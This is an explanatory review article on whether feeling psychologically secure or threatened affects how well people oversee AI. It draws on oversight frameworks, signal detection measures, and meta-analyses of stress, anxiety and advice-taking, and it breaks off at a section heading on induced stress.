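# Does psychological security improve human capacity to oversee AI?

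## What does the claim mean, and how could it be tested?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring, questioning, correcting or stopping AI systems, and setting the rules for them. Psychological security is a person's sense that they are not under serious threat and can cope with what may come. The claim is that people oversee AI better when they feel secure than when they feel threatened. If this is true, anyone who wants good oversight has to consider the overseers' state of mind as well as their training and powers.

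*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a strong version of the claim. It applies to AI policy a model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, in which a frightening message moves people to deal with the danger only if they also believe they can do something effective about it. Otherwise they manage their own fear by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. According to the essay, legislators who think AI is very dangerous and their own tools are very weak will therefore put off decisions or make symbolic gestures. The claim is plausible, but the essay is theoretical and presents no new data. The claim is also hard to assess because "threatened", "oversee" and "worse" can each mean several different things.

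### Security and its neighbours

Wang, Long and colleagues report in *Measuring the Psychological Security of Urban Residents* (2019) that Abraham Maslow thought of psychological security as feeling confident, safe and free instead of afraid or anxious, and above all as feeling that one's needs are met and will go on being met. Later definitions in their review put more weight on certainty and control, meaning how much danger a person senses and how powerful or powerless they feel in the face of it. These perceptions don't always go together. A surgeon may see grave danger and feel able to handle it, while someone else may feel helpless without facing any particular danger. Security is a person's own judgment, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people. The scale that Wang and colleagues built for city dwellers has 20 items, and its indicators include the risks people perceive in technology.

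Psychological security is different from psychological safety, which is a shared belief in a team that nobody will punish a member for speaking up or admitting an error. Psychological safety is usually measured with a seven-item scale by the management scholar Amy Edmondson. *The impact of moral leadership on physical education teachers’ innovation behavior* gives a typical item: "I am able to bring up problems and tough issues in this organization." A content reviewer who trusts her team but fears losing her job has psychological safety without psychological security. Researchers do not always distinguish the two (Wang and colleagues list Edmondson's scale among the measures of security), so it helps to check which questions a study used.

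Optimism is the expectation that things will go well. A person can expect a bad outcome and still feel secure if they believe they can cope with it. Complacency is a lapse of attention by someone who assumes there is nothing to find. Experiments are needed to find out whether secure people become complacent, because defining security as a good thing does not answer that question.

Feeling safe does not guarantee being safe. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review the treatment plans of an AI tool called DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more and feel safer because a doctor has signed them, but they are no safer if the doctor catches no errors.

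Kaj Sotala's *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time* answers people who believe that nobody should feel safe while AI might soon end the world. He compares the feeling of safety to the readiness level of a military unit. A commander does not keep troops at full alert just because an attack is possible, since full alert burns fuel, tires the soldiers and stops them doing other work. On this view, people can feel safe without believing the danger is zero, because the feeling reflects a low estimate of immediate danger and a decision to spend resources elsewhere. Sotala adds that bodily alarm evolved for threats one can flee or fight, and that neither response works against unaligned AI some years off. His argument rests on the function of fear and includes no measurements of anyone's judgment about AI. It does show that a person can take a risk seriously without feeling afraid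 all day, which must at least be possible for the claim about oversight to hold.

### Who oversees, and what the job takes

The doctor who checks DocBot's plans is a reviewer, an overseer who sees many AI outputs and approves or changes each one. Another kind of overseer sits on a release committee at an AI company. She reads a new model's safety test results, knows that a rival plans to launch in the same month, and has to decide whether the model should be released. Officials and voters set the rules that both of them work under. For example, a legislator might have to choose how much computing power a developer may use in training before it must report to the government.

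Reviewers get many cases and sometimes learn quickly whether they were right. The committee makes only a handful of decisions a year. The legislator may never find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different threshold. We may therefore learn little about one of these jobs from a finding about another.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk at all. Their definition has four conditions:

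- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives none.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and pick an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on that action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars on a dull night, and whose mind cannot help wandering, has lost it.
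- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that wins out.

Threat could plausibly act on the last three. A frightened reviewer may miss things, fail to concentrate, or care more about protecting herself than about the patient. Threat can do little to causal power, and neither can reassurance, because a calm overseer with no authority to stop anything is still ineffective. Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen example factors that help or hinder oversight. The list includes exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias (using a machine's answer in place of one's own search for information) but not fear, though they mention that accountability may make overseers feel stressed. In their account, people who must explain their decisions may also pay closer attention, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

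*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns similar ideas into a working framework. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and to intervene, and it considers oversight effective if harms become less likely and less severe. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then depends on whether she is able and willing to act, and on whether a workable action exists.

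The framework also distinguishes between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In real-time oversight, people oversee single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look at a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. The doctor does real-time oversight, and the release committee does something close to systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat law as part of the surroundings in which oversight happens, so legislators fall outside these layers and applying the framework to them extends it.

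People have trouble telling good AI outputs from bad ones even in ordinary conditions, so feeling secure doesn't guarantee good oversight. In-Mind raises the question of how often a doctor would know which of DocBot's plans to overrule if DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. Any harm from threat adds to this difficulty, and it may turn out to be a small part of the total problem.

### From threat to worse oversight

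The claim is really a chain:

*framing or danger → felt threat → altered thinking → worse oversight*

Suppose an executive tells the release committee that the company will collapse if a rival launches first. The committee members feel threatened, so they consider fewer possibilities or hold on harder to the plan they already had. As a result, they approve a model they would otherwise have held back. Any of these steps might not happen. Some members may have heard the speech before and feel nothing. Others may feel threatened but think as well as usual, or think differently without harming this decision.

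Even if every link in the chain holds, the overall effect may be small. In the simplest model, where each step influences only the next and the relations are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between successive steps. Three correlations of 0.3, a respectable size in psychology, give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. An effect that small would be very hard to detect and might not be worth a manager's time. Real minds may not follow this model, and a framing might affect decisions other than through fear. But the arithmetic is a good reason not to combine findings from three separate literatures and treat the claim as proved.

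A direct test would randomly assign overseers to a threatening or neutral condition, check that those in the threatening condition felt threatened, and score their decisions on AI outputs whose quality the experimenter already knows. Few experiments come close to this, so most of the evidence covers only single links in the chain from psychological security to better oversight, and much of it comes from tasks that don't involve AI.

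The claim also has two parts, that threat impairs oversight and that added security improves it, and evidence for one does not establish the other. Suppose an experiment finds that threatened reviewers do worse than a neutral group. Most people in the neutral group probably feel secure enough already, so making them feel more secure might do nothing, or it might make them careless. To test the second part, an experimenter needs to compare the neutral group with a group given *added* security. The method of adding it also matters, because a permanent contract, a breathing exercise and a speech about how well everything is going would each have effects besides the feeling of security.

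The source of the fear also matters. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, distinguish incidental affect, which has nothing to do with the decision, from integral affect, which is part of how a person sees the thing they are deciding about. If a reviewer worries about layoffs while she checks a chatbot's answers, her worry is incidental. If she worries because one of the answers looks like instructions for making a poison, it is integral. Relieving the first worry would not make her a worse reviewer, but relieving the second might, because worrying about such answers is close to being her job. *How much Fear?*, a study of how people value wildlife conservation, makes the general point that fear arising from a decision can be a useful signal to proceed with caution.

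Talk of an AI race can cause fear that is integral to one overseer's decision and incidental to another's. For the legislator deciding on a reporting rule, the fear is integral because the behaviour of rival countries is part of the question. The same fear is incidental for the doctor, since those countries' behaviour has no bearing on whether DocBot has the right dose. Västfjäll and colleagues found that researchers had seldom studied the two kinds of emotion together. That gap matters because overseers are likely to feel both at once.

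### What would count as worse

A frightened reviewer may flag more outputs, but counting alarms alone will not show whether her oversight has improved or deteriorated. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, a method psychologists have long used to study decisions on uncertain evidence. It measures *sensitivity* (d′), which is how well the reviewer tells bad outputs from good ones, separately from the *criterion* (c), which is how much evidence she needs before she raises an alarm.

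Both come from two observed rates. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that she flags. In the form that Benk and Miller use in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. A reviewer with a negative c needs less evidence than a neutral reviewer, and one with a positive c needs more.

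Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c and z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. She starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0, and fear then affects her in one of two ways.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unafraid | 2 | 0 | 17 | 155 | 84% |
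| Fear lowers the criterion only | 2 | −0.5 | 19 | 302 | 70% |
| Fear halves sensitivity only | 1 | 0 | 14 | 302 | 69% |

In both frightened cases z(false-alarm rate) is −0.5, so the false-alarm rate is the same. A manager who watched only false alarms would see them nearly double and could not tell why. The share of correct decisions is also nearly the same, at 70% and 69%, even though the reviewer lets one harmful output through in one case and six in the other. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, warns against using percent correct because it mixes how well people discriminate with how readily they say yes.

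The number of hits would answer the question, but with only 20 harmful outputs, chance alone will often change it by one or two in either direction. A single session with one reviewer is therefore weak evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work, recommends estimating sensitivity over several items. It also recommends a small correction to the counts, because a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite.

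Halved sensitivity is plainly worse, but whether a lower criterion is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Going from c = 0 to c = −0.5 catches 1.8 more harmful outputs (before rounding) but raises 147 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if one missed harm is worse than about 80 false alarms. That is surely true when the output could help someone make a weapon and a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time, but the change makes things much worse when the harm is only a clumsy line in a marketing email.

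*Measuring the Human Contribution* also gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common good outputs are relative to bad ones, and on how much is at stake in a good output relative to a bad one. Here good outputs outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so the neutral criterion is best only if 49 times as much is at stake in a bad output as in a good one. If even more is at stake in a bad output, the reviewer should flag outputs more readily.

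A jumpy reviewer's extra alarms can make the system as a whole less safe, though, if somebody has to follow them up. Suppose a team has time to investigate 200 alarms. The unafraid reviewer raises 172, so the team investigates them all and finds 17 harmful outputs. The reviewer with the lowered criterion raises 321. If the team picks 200 of these at random, it will find about 12 harmful outputs, even though her own hit rate is higher than the unafraid reviewer's.

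People's criterion, or how much evidence they need before saying yes, can shift without a detectable change in their accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ detectably in overall accuracy or sensitivity. But the people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and their criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion shifted just as much. The participants were under no particular threat, so the experiment did not test the effects of fear. But if the main effect of fear on overseers is a shift in criterion, a study that reports only accuracy could miss it.

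All of this assumes someone knows which outputs were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this holds for much of the oversight that European law requires. Their example is an AI system that picks candidates for job interviews. Its maker might define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, but it is unclear whether the person overseeing the system at another company has to accept that definition. Until someone settles the standard, researchers can't count how many bad outputs the overseer caught. The difficulty is greater for a release committee that makes three decisions a year, and even greater for voters. For them, researchers have to use indirect signs of good judgment, such as how much information people look for and whether they change their minds when the evidence changes. The policy half of the claim depends on these weaker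 measures.

The method makes the claim falsifiable, at least for reviewers. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in a passage from 2000 that Sotala quotes, predict that fear changes the criterion. A person who is alone at night and afraid of a stalker needs less evidence before reacting, and so notices more real threats but also raises more false alarms. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports a test in which 52 people looked for targets while they were either safe or at risk of an electric shock. The criterion did not change detectably, but sensitivity rose under threat, from a d′ of 1.55 to 1.66, and hits rose from 65% to 68%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim about oversight were true. But spotting a target is not much like reading a safety report, and the fear of a shock does not come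 from the task itself.

How much one such result should count depends partly on its effect size, which measures how big a difference is, not how confident we can be that it exists. A common version, Cohen's d (unrelated to d′), divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The rise in hits under threat of shock had a d of 0.36. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Its estimate is steadier than any single experiment's, but it is still affected by the studies' faults, and it will be too high if researchers left their failures unpublished. A preregistered replication guards against that. Researchers repeat an earlier experiment after publicly recording their plan, including how many people they will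 test and how they will analyse the results, so that they can't search for a favourable analysis once they have the data.

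## Do stress and anxiety narrow thinking?

Many studies have examined how feeling threatened changes thinking, partly because psychologists can induce stress in fifteen minutes. Acute stress is a short bodily and mental response to a demand that seems to exceed a person's resources. State anxiety is feeling anxious now, and trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel that way. Most theorists expect all three to impair thinking, but they disagree about how, and not all of them describe the impairment as narrowing.

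### How threat could change thinking

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. The person keeps using central cues but stops using peripheral ones, which are only sometimes or partly relevant. Suppose a doctor is checking a treatment plan from DocBot, the hypothetical hospital tool. The dose is a central cue, and a line on the second page about the patient's weak kidneys is a peripheral one. Mild arousal may help the doctor, because she stops noticing the conversation in the corridor. With more arousal, she may also miss the line about the kidneys and approve a dose that would be right for most patients but not for this one.

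This rise and fall looks like the inverted U in many textbooks, in which people perform best at moderate arousal. *When less is more* (Hanoch and Vitouch, 2004) notes that Easterbrook's theory has been a popular explanation of the curve, which is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. In 1908, Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, giving them an electric shock for each wrong choice. They varied the strength of the shock and how hard it was to tell the boxes apart, and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn. The mice learned fastest with a moderate shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the boxes were easy to tell apart, they learned faster as the shocks got stronger.

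Yerkes and Dodson's experiment on mice is weak evidence about anxious people. They used only a few mice at each shock level, and they measured speed of learning, not arousal or judgment. The shock was also the penalty for a mistake, so a stronger one gave the mice more reason to learn as well as more to fear. The theory that performance peaks at moderate stress is also hard to test. Unless someone says in advance where the peak is, no result can count against the theory, because people can be placed below the peak if stress helps them and above it if stress hurts them.

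*Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) presents attentional control theory, in which worry takes up part of working memory, the small store where people hold and work on information for a few seconds. According to the theory, anxious people also find it harder to keep their attention where they want it, because conspicuous things, especially threatening ones, draw it away. They should therefore be worse at ignoring distractions and at shifting attention between tasks.

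Eysenck and colleagues argue that people who feel threatened do best to spread their attention widely, because concentrating hard on one spot is dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of Easterbrook's claim that arousal narrows attention. Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, also concluded from eight studies that Easterbrook's hypothesis needs serious qualification. A frightened reviewer might stare at one alarming sentence or skim the whole page without taking it in, and these failures would need different remedies.

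Anxious people can often make up for the loss. Eysenck and colleagues expect anxiety to harm efficiency (how good the result is for the time and effort spent) more than effectiveness (how good the result is). Some of their clearest evidence comes from reading experiments by Manuel Calvo and others, in which anxious readers who knew they would be evaluated looked back at earlier text more often than calm readers did. When the experimenters prevented this by showing the text at a fixed pace, the anxious readers murmured the words to themselves instead. As long as they could use at least one of these strategies, they understood as much as the calm readers. Similarly, an anxious member of a release committee may reach the same conclusion as her colleagues if she has an extra hour to reread the safety report, but a worse one if she doesn't.

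Other researchers explain the effects of stress through hormones. The body releases noradrenaline, dopamine and adrenaline quickly, and cortisol more slowly. According to *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, these changes weaken control by the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, and strengthen the amygdala, which responds to threat. Amy Arnsten and Patricia Goldman-Rakic studied dopamine's role in non-human primates. *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* summarises their finding that the prefrontal cortex functions badly with either too little or too much dopamine stimulation. This is another inverted U, but it is better founded because it links a specific chemical to a specific brain region. Still, research on dopamine in monkeys is only indirect evidence about how stress affects people deciding whether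 to release an AI model.

### What the pooled experiments show

A standard way to produce acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. A participant has five minutes to prepare a speech for a job interview. The experimenters then take away her notes, and she speaks for five minutes to two people in lab coats, who film her without smiling or nodding. Finally, she does five minutes of difficult arithmetic aloud, starting again whenever she makes a mistake. Other experimenters have people hold a hand in ice-cold water, sometimes while someone watches.

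*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. It measured effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A negative value means people did worse under stress.

| Ability | Studies | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between rules) | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
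| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) | 16 | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition (holding back a habitual response) | 6 | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small. With a g of −0.20, the average stressed person has about the same working memory as someone at the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The effect was −0.30 when people had to hold a lot in mind, and −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had to hold less. This fits the idea that stress uses up part of a limited working memory, which would do little harm when a task leaves some of it free. It also suggests that stress affects someone comparing several test results more than someone checking a single sentence.

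The estimate for flexibility comes from only 280 people. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, a 2023 experiment, found that stress made it easier for people to switch between kinds of eye movement, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

The results for inhibition bear most directly on narrowing, because a person whose attention has narrowed should be better at ignoring distractions. Shields and colleagues found that stress made people worse at it, but Dang (2017) objected in a commentary to how they had classified the tasks. For example, they had counted repeating a string of digits as a test of ignoring distractions, though most researchers treat it as a memory test. They had also counted a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, which Dang thought tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. When Dang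 moved the four studies that used this task into that category, the benefit of stress for response inhibition shrank from 0.30 to 0.06 and was no longer significant. That left only four studies of ignoring distractions, and Dang had doubts about two of them. The other two had small effects in opposite directions.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original classification with two arguments. First, people who do well on the disputed key-pressing task also do well on tests of sustained attention, but not on standard tests of holding back a response. Second, stress affected this task (−0.29) and the other cognitive inhibition tasks (−0.18) similarly. The second argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that stress affects the two kinds of inhibition differently, which Dang disputes. Shields agreed with Dang that the effects of stress on inhibition are unsettled. The dispute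 doesn't affect the finding on working memory, but it means we can't rely on the finding we would need to judge whether attention narrows.

Cortisol does not explain the pattern either. Shields and colleagues compared their results with experiments in which people took cortisol without being under stress. Their working memory got worse at first but later improved, while the harm from real stress grew with time. Cortisol alone had no detectable effect on flexibility or on ignoring distractions. A rise in cortisol shows that an experimenter has produced a bodily stress response, but it doesn't measure all the effects of stress.

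Studies of anxiety have had similar results to studies of stress. A 2016 meta-analysis by Tim Moran covered 177 samples with about 22,000 people and found that more anxious people had poorer working memory (g ≈ −0.33). Spalding and Nicholls (2021), in *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention*, note that the effect was consistent for verbal and spatial material but not for purely visual material, which few researchers have studied. A newer analysis, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control*, covered 58 studies with 8,292 people and found that anxious people had worse control of their attention. Much of this evidence comes from comparing people who are already anxious with people who are not. Anxiety may weaken working memory, but people who struggle to keep track of things may also have more to be anxious about.

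Experiments that make people anxious avoid this problem. In *Independent replications reveal anterior and posterior cingulate cortex activation*, Buehler, Lowther and colleagues (2024) showed 92 people faces, some while they were safe and some while they were at risk of an electric shock. People were worse at recognising the faces they had first seen under threat. This was a preregistered replication, and the effect also held when the researchers pooled their data with two earlier studies, for 210 people in all. In the experiment described earlier, a threat of shock made people slightly better at spotting targets. The same sort of fear may therefore make people better at noticing things but worse at remembering them, and an overseer who compares today's output with last week's needs to notice and remember.

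### Stress, choices and beliefs

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 studies in 2016 and found that stress shifted choices slightly towards risky, reward-seeking and disadvantageous options overall (d = 0.17). *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2017) reports that this effect was significant only in situations where seeking rewards and taking risks is a bad strategy, such as a card game in which the decks with the biggest prizes lose money in the long run. In those situations d was 0.26, and elsewhere it was about zero. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment with men, also found that stress reduced the share of choices that paid off in the long term.

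Studies that measure attitudes to risk and delay more directly have mostly not found that stress makes people reckless and short-sighted. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) put some of their 194 participants through a group version of the Trier test, then had everyone choose between pairs of coin tosses, one safer and one riskier. They had preregistered the prediction that stress would make people take more risks, but it made no significant difference. In a further analysis, which they had not preregistered, they found substantial evidence that stress caused no change. However, their experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47, so it could easily have missed one as small as Starcke and Brand's.

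Parslow and Rose also suggest that careless mistakes may explain why earlier results conflict. In the 16 similar studies they list, stress increased risk-taking in some, reduced it in others, and made no difference in the rest. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reports a similar conflict in research on sex differences, where some experimenters found that stress makes men take more risks and others found that it makes them more careful. In Parslow and Rose's task, the prize for the riskier toss grew from one choice to the next, so a consistent person would switch to it once and never go back. Someone who accidentally picks the safer toss further down the list will seem more cautious than she is. If stress makes people more careless, a researcher who only counts safe choices will mistake that carelessness for caution. Only two of the 16 studies acknowledged this problem.

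*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stress makes people prefer a smaller reward now (say €20) to a larger one later (€40 in a month). An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies had found a moderate-to-large effect. But some of those studies measured stress with questionnaires about people's lives, and people with hard lives may have good reasons to take the money now. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that put people under stress, and found no significant effect in 11 studies (−0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.20). It made no difference whether the stressor was physical or social, or whether the money was real. The interval is wide enough to include a medium effect in one direction and a small one in the other, so stress may still have some effect on patience, but there is no good evidence that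 it makes people less patient.

Stress may have just as little effect on beliefs. People who say they are under stress are more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and *The effect of acute stress response on conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) tested whether the stress response causes this. In an experiment with 115 participants, medical students who were put under stress had a substantial rise in cortisol but were no more likely to endorse conspiracy theories or to see a conspiracy in new information. An experiment of this size can't exclude a small effect.

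For legislators, these null results may matter more than the findings on memory, because voting on AI rules requires weighing present benefits against later dangers, deciding how much risk to accept, and judging claims about what rivals are secretly doing. If stress harmed policy mainly by making people impatient, reckless or paranoid, these experiments should have shown it. But none of them tested whether stressed people can still solve hard problems, which is closer to what reviewers do.

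### Hard problems with right answers

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested this with 42 participants, mostly university students. On one day they took the Trier test, and on another they talked about their hobbies and did easy arithmetic with nobody watching. Half had the stressful day first. After each session, all participants worked on 72 problems and earned a small payment for each correct answer.

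Each problem showed eight items with weights and values, a weight limit and a target value. The student had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination of the items reached the target without going over the limit. In one problem, the limit was 80 kg and the target was $158. The right answer is yes, because five of the items weigh 75 kg together and are worth $165, but finding them takes some juggling. The researchers measured how hard each problem was with a formula:

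hardness measure = |target value − best achievable value| ÷ total value of all items

A smaller number means a harder problem. In this example the number is 7 ÷ 224, or about 0.03, which was typical of the hard problems, while the easy ones were about 0.10. The students got 90% of the easy problems right and 69% of the hard ones.

The main analysis covered the 27 students whose cortisol clearly rose. Students with stronger cortisol responses made worse decisions, with accuracy falling by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of cortisol (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1). Among these students, stress reduced accuracy about as much on easy problems as on hard ones, although the researchers had expected a larger effect on hard ones. In the full sample, the effect was concentrated in the hard problems, but only with one of the three measures of stress they tried.

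*Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026), an article for general readers, summarizes the same data rather differently, saying that stress had little or no effect until it was combined with time pressure. The students used all 40 seconds on 36% of the problems. On those problems, each standard deviation increase in cortisol went with a drop of 4.5 points in accuracy. On the rest, the drop was only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The average of the two drops, weighted by the share of problems in each group, is about 2 points, close to the overall 1.7. The paper's abstract reports both findings but puts the average first, while Doroc's article puts time pressure first.

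The average is the safer finding. The researchers noticed the pattern in problems on which students ran out of time only while analysing the data, and they had not preregistered the study. They also didn't control who ran out of time, because everyone had the same limit. Students with higher cortisol ran out slightly more often, and people tend to run out on problems they find difficult. That stress impairs performance mainly when people are rushed is therefore a plausible hypothesis from one small sample, and Doroc and colleagues are now trying to replicate the finding.

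They also found that stressed students who ran out of time said "no" more often. This slightly improved accuracy when "no" was correct, but when the right answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, not much better than chance. Eye-tracking suggested that these students looked at more items and spent less time on each. That finding is tentative, but it looks more like the scattered attention that Eysenck and colleagues describe than the narrowed attention that Easterbrook describes.

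It is unclear whether the students' feelings had much to do with their mistakes. Their cortisol was only weakly correlated with how stressed they said they were (0.11) and had no detectable correlation with their negative emotions. Psychological security is a feeling, so the link between cortisol and mistakes is only indirect evidence about it.

### From students to overseers

Doroc and colleagues excluded people who were over 35, on medication, in psychotherapy or going through a stressful period. Such exclusions make sense in an experiment, and Shields and colleagues found larger effects on working memory in studies that did more to remove outside influences. But they also exclude many people who oversee AI. *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*, a 2023 study, suggests that results from students may not hold for older people.

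Laboratory stress also differs from the stress overseers face. The Trier test is over in fifteen minutes and is unrelated to the problems that follow. A release committee may worry for months about a rival's launch, which is also part of what it has to weigh in its decision. Shields and colleagues point out that experimenters can hardly put people under chronic stress, and that doing so would probably be unethical. We therefore can't learn from the laboratory evidence whether overseers get used to long pressure or are worn down by it.

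The students were also new to the task, having done only eight practice problems. An experienced reviewer handles routine outputs largely by habit, which should take less working memory, so stress should disrupt her work less. But habit helps little with unfamiliar outputs, which may be the ones she most needs to catch.

Overseers also need to know when they might be wrong, so that they can ask for a second opinion. Psychologists call this metacognition, and measure its efficiency by how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right, adjusting for how good they are at the task. *Hot metacognition* (Smith, Bisby and colleagues, 2024) found that metacognition was poorer after acute stress. If the same is true of reviewers, a stressed reviewer might make more mistakes and also send the wrong cases to her supervisor.

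The knapsack results suggest that reviewers with strict time limits may also approve faulty outputs because their search was cut short. A student who had searched for 40 seconds and found no combination would naturally answer "no", and a reviewer who has found no faults will naturally approve the output. If stress and a deadline together push people towards the answer that fits an unfinished search, stressed reviewers will let more harmful outputs through. A manager who looked only for extra alarms would miss this. None of these experiments used AI outputs, so this is an inference, but it suggests giving rushed reviewers more time before trying to calm them down. Students' accuracy was 13.6 points lower when they ran out of time, several times the difference associated with one standard deviation of cortisol, though some of that drop must reflect how hard those problems were.

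## Do people under stress judge AI advice worse?

In some experiments, people worked under pressure while an AI advised them. These experiments come closer to testing the claim about oversight than those on memory and attention do, but the kind of pressure varied. Some researchers induced stress, some set a countdown, some put money at stake, and some kept people awake all night. Only inducing stress directly targets the feeling of threat. A person with a ten-second limit may be calm but lack the time to look properly, and a student who hasn't slept is tired but not necessarily afraid. Even if all four kinds of pressure made people worse at judging advice, we wouldn't know that insecurity was the reason.

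### Measuring how people use advice

In most of these experiments, a person answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an AI says 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative number means she moved away from it. According to research reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, though moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of their own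 estimate.

The weight of advice measures how far people moved, but not whether they were right to move. For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers can use two other measures, which Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, explains. Their formal names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but "repair rate" and "survival rate" are easier to remember:

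repair rate = wrong first answers that correct advice put right ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

survival rate = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A low survival rate suggests that people follow AI advice when it is wrong (overreliance), and a low repair rate suggests that they reject it when it is right (underreliance). Both rates matter under the definition of good reliance used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, because it requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

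For example, suppose a reviewer decides whether each of 100 chatbot answers is harmful, then sees an AI tool's classification before making her final decision. Alone, she is right about 70 answers and the tool is right about 80. They are both right about 60 and both wrong about 10, which leaves 20 where only the tool is right and 10 where only she is. Stress could change her final decisions in several ways.

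| Reviewer | Repairs (of 20) | Survivals (of 10) | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Stressed, follows the tool more | 16 | 5 | 81 |
| Stressed, distrusts the tool | 6 | 9 | 75 |
| Stressed, worse at telling good advice from bad | 10 | 6 | 76 |

The reviewer who follows the tool more gives up half of her correct answers when it contradicts them, but she still gets slightly more right overall because the tool is usually right when they disagree. She may do more damage, though, if most of the tool's mistakes are dangerous answers labeled harmless. The reviewer who distrusts the tool resists bad advice best but has the worst total. Liu found a similar trade-off in data from a task about art, where people whose performance dropped less when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

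The last row best fits the claim that stress damages judgment, because people accept correct advice less often and also reject wrong advice less often. If one rate rises while the other falls, stress may only have changed how readily people follow advice. The first pattern resembles a loss of sensitivity in signal detection, and the second resembles a shift in criterion. A study that reports only how much people rely on advice can't distinguish the two.

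### Induced stress

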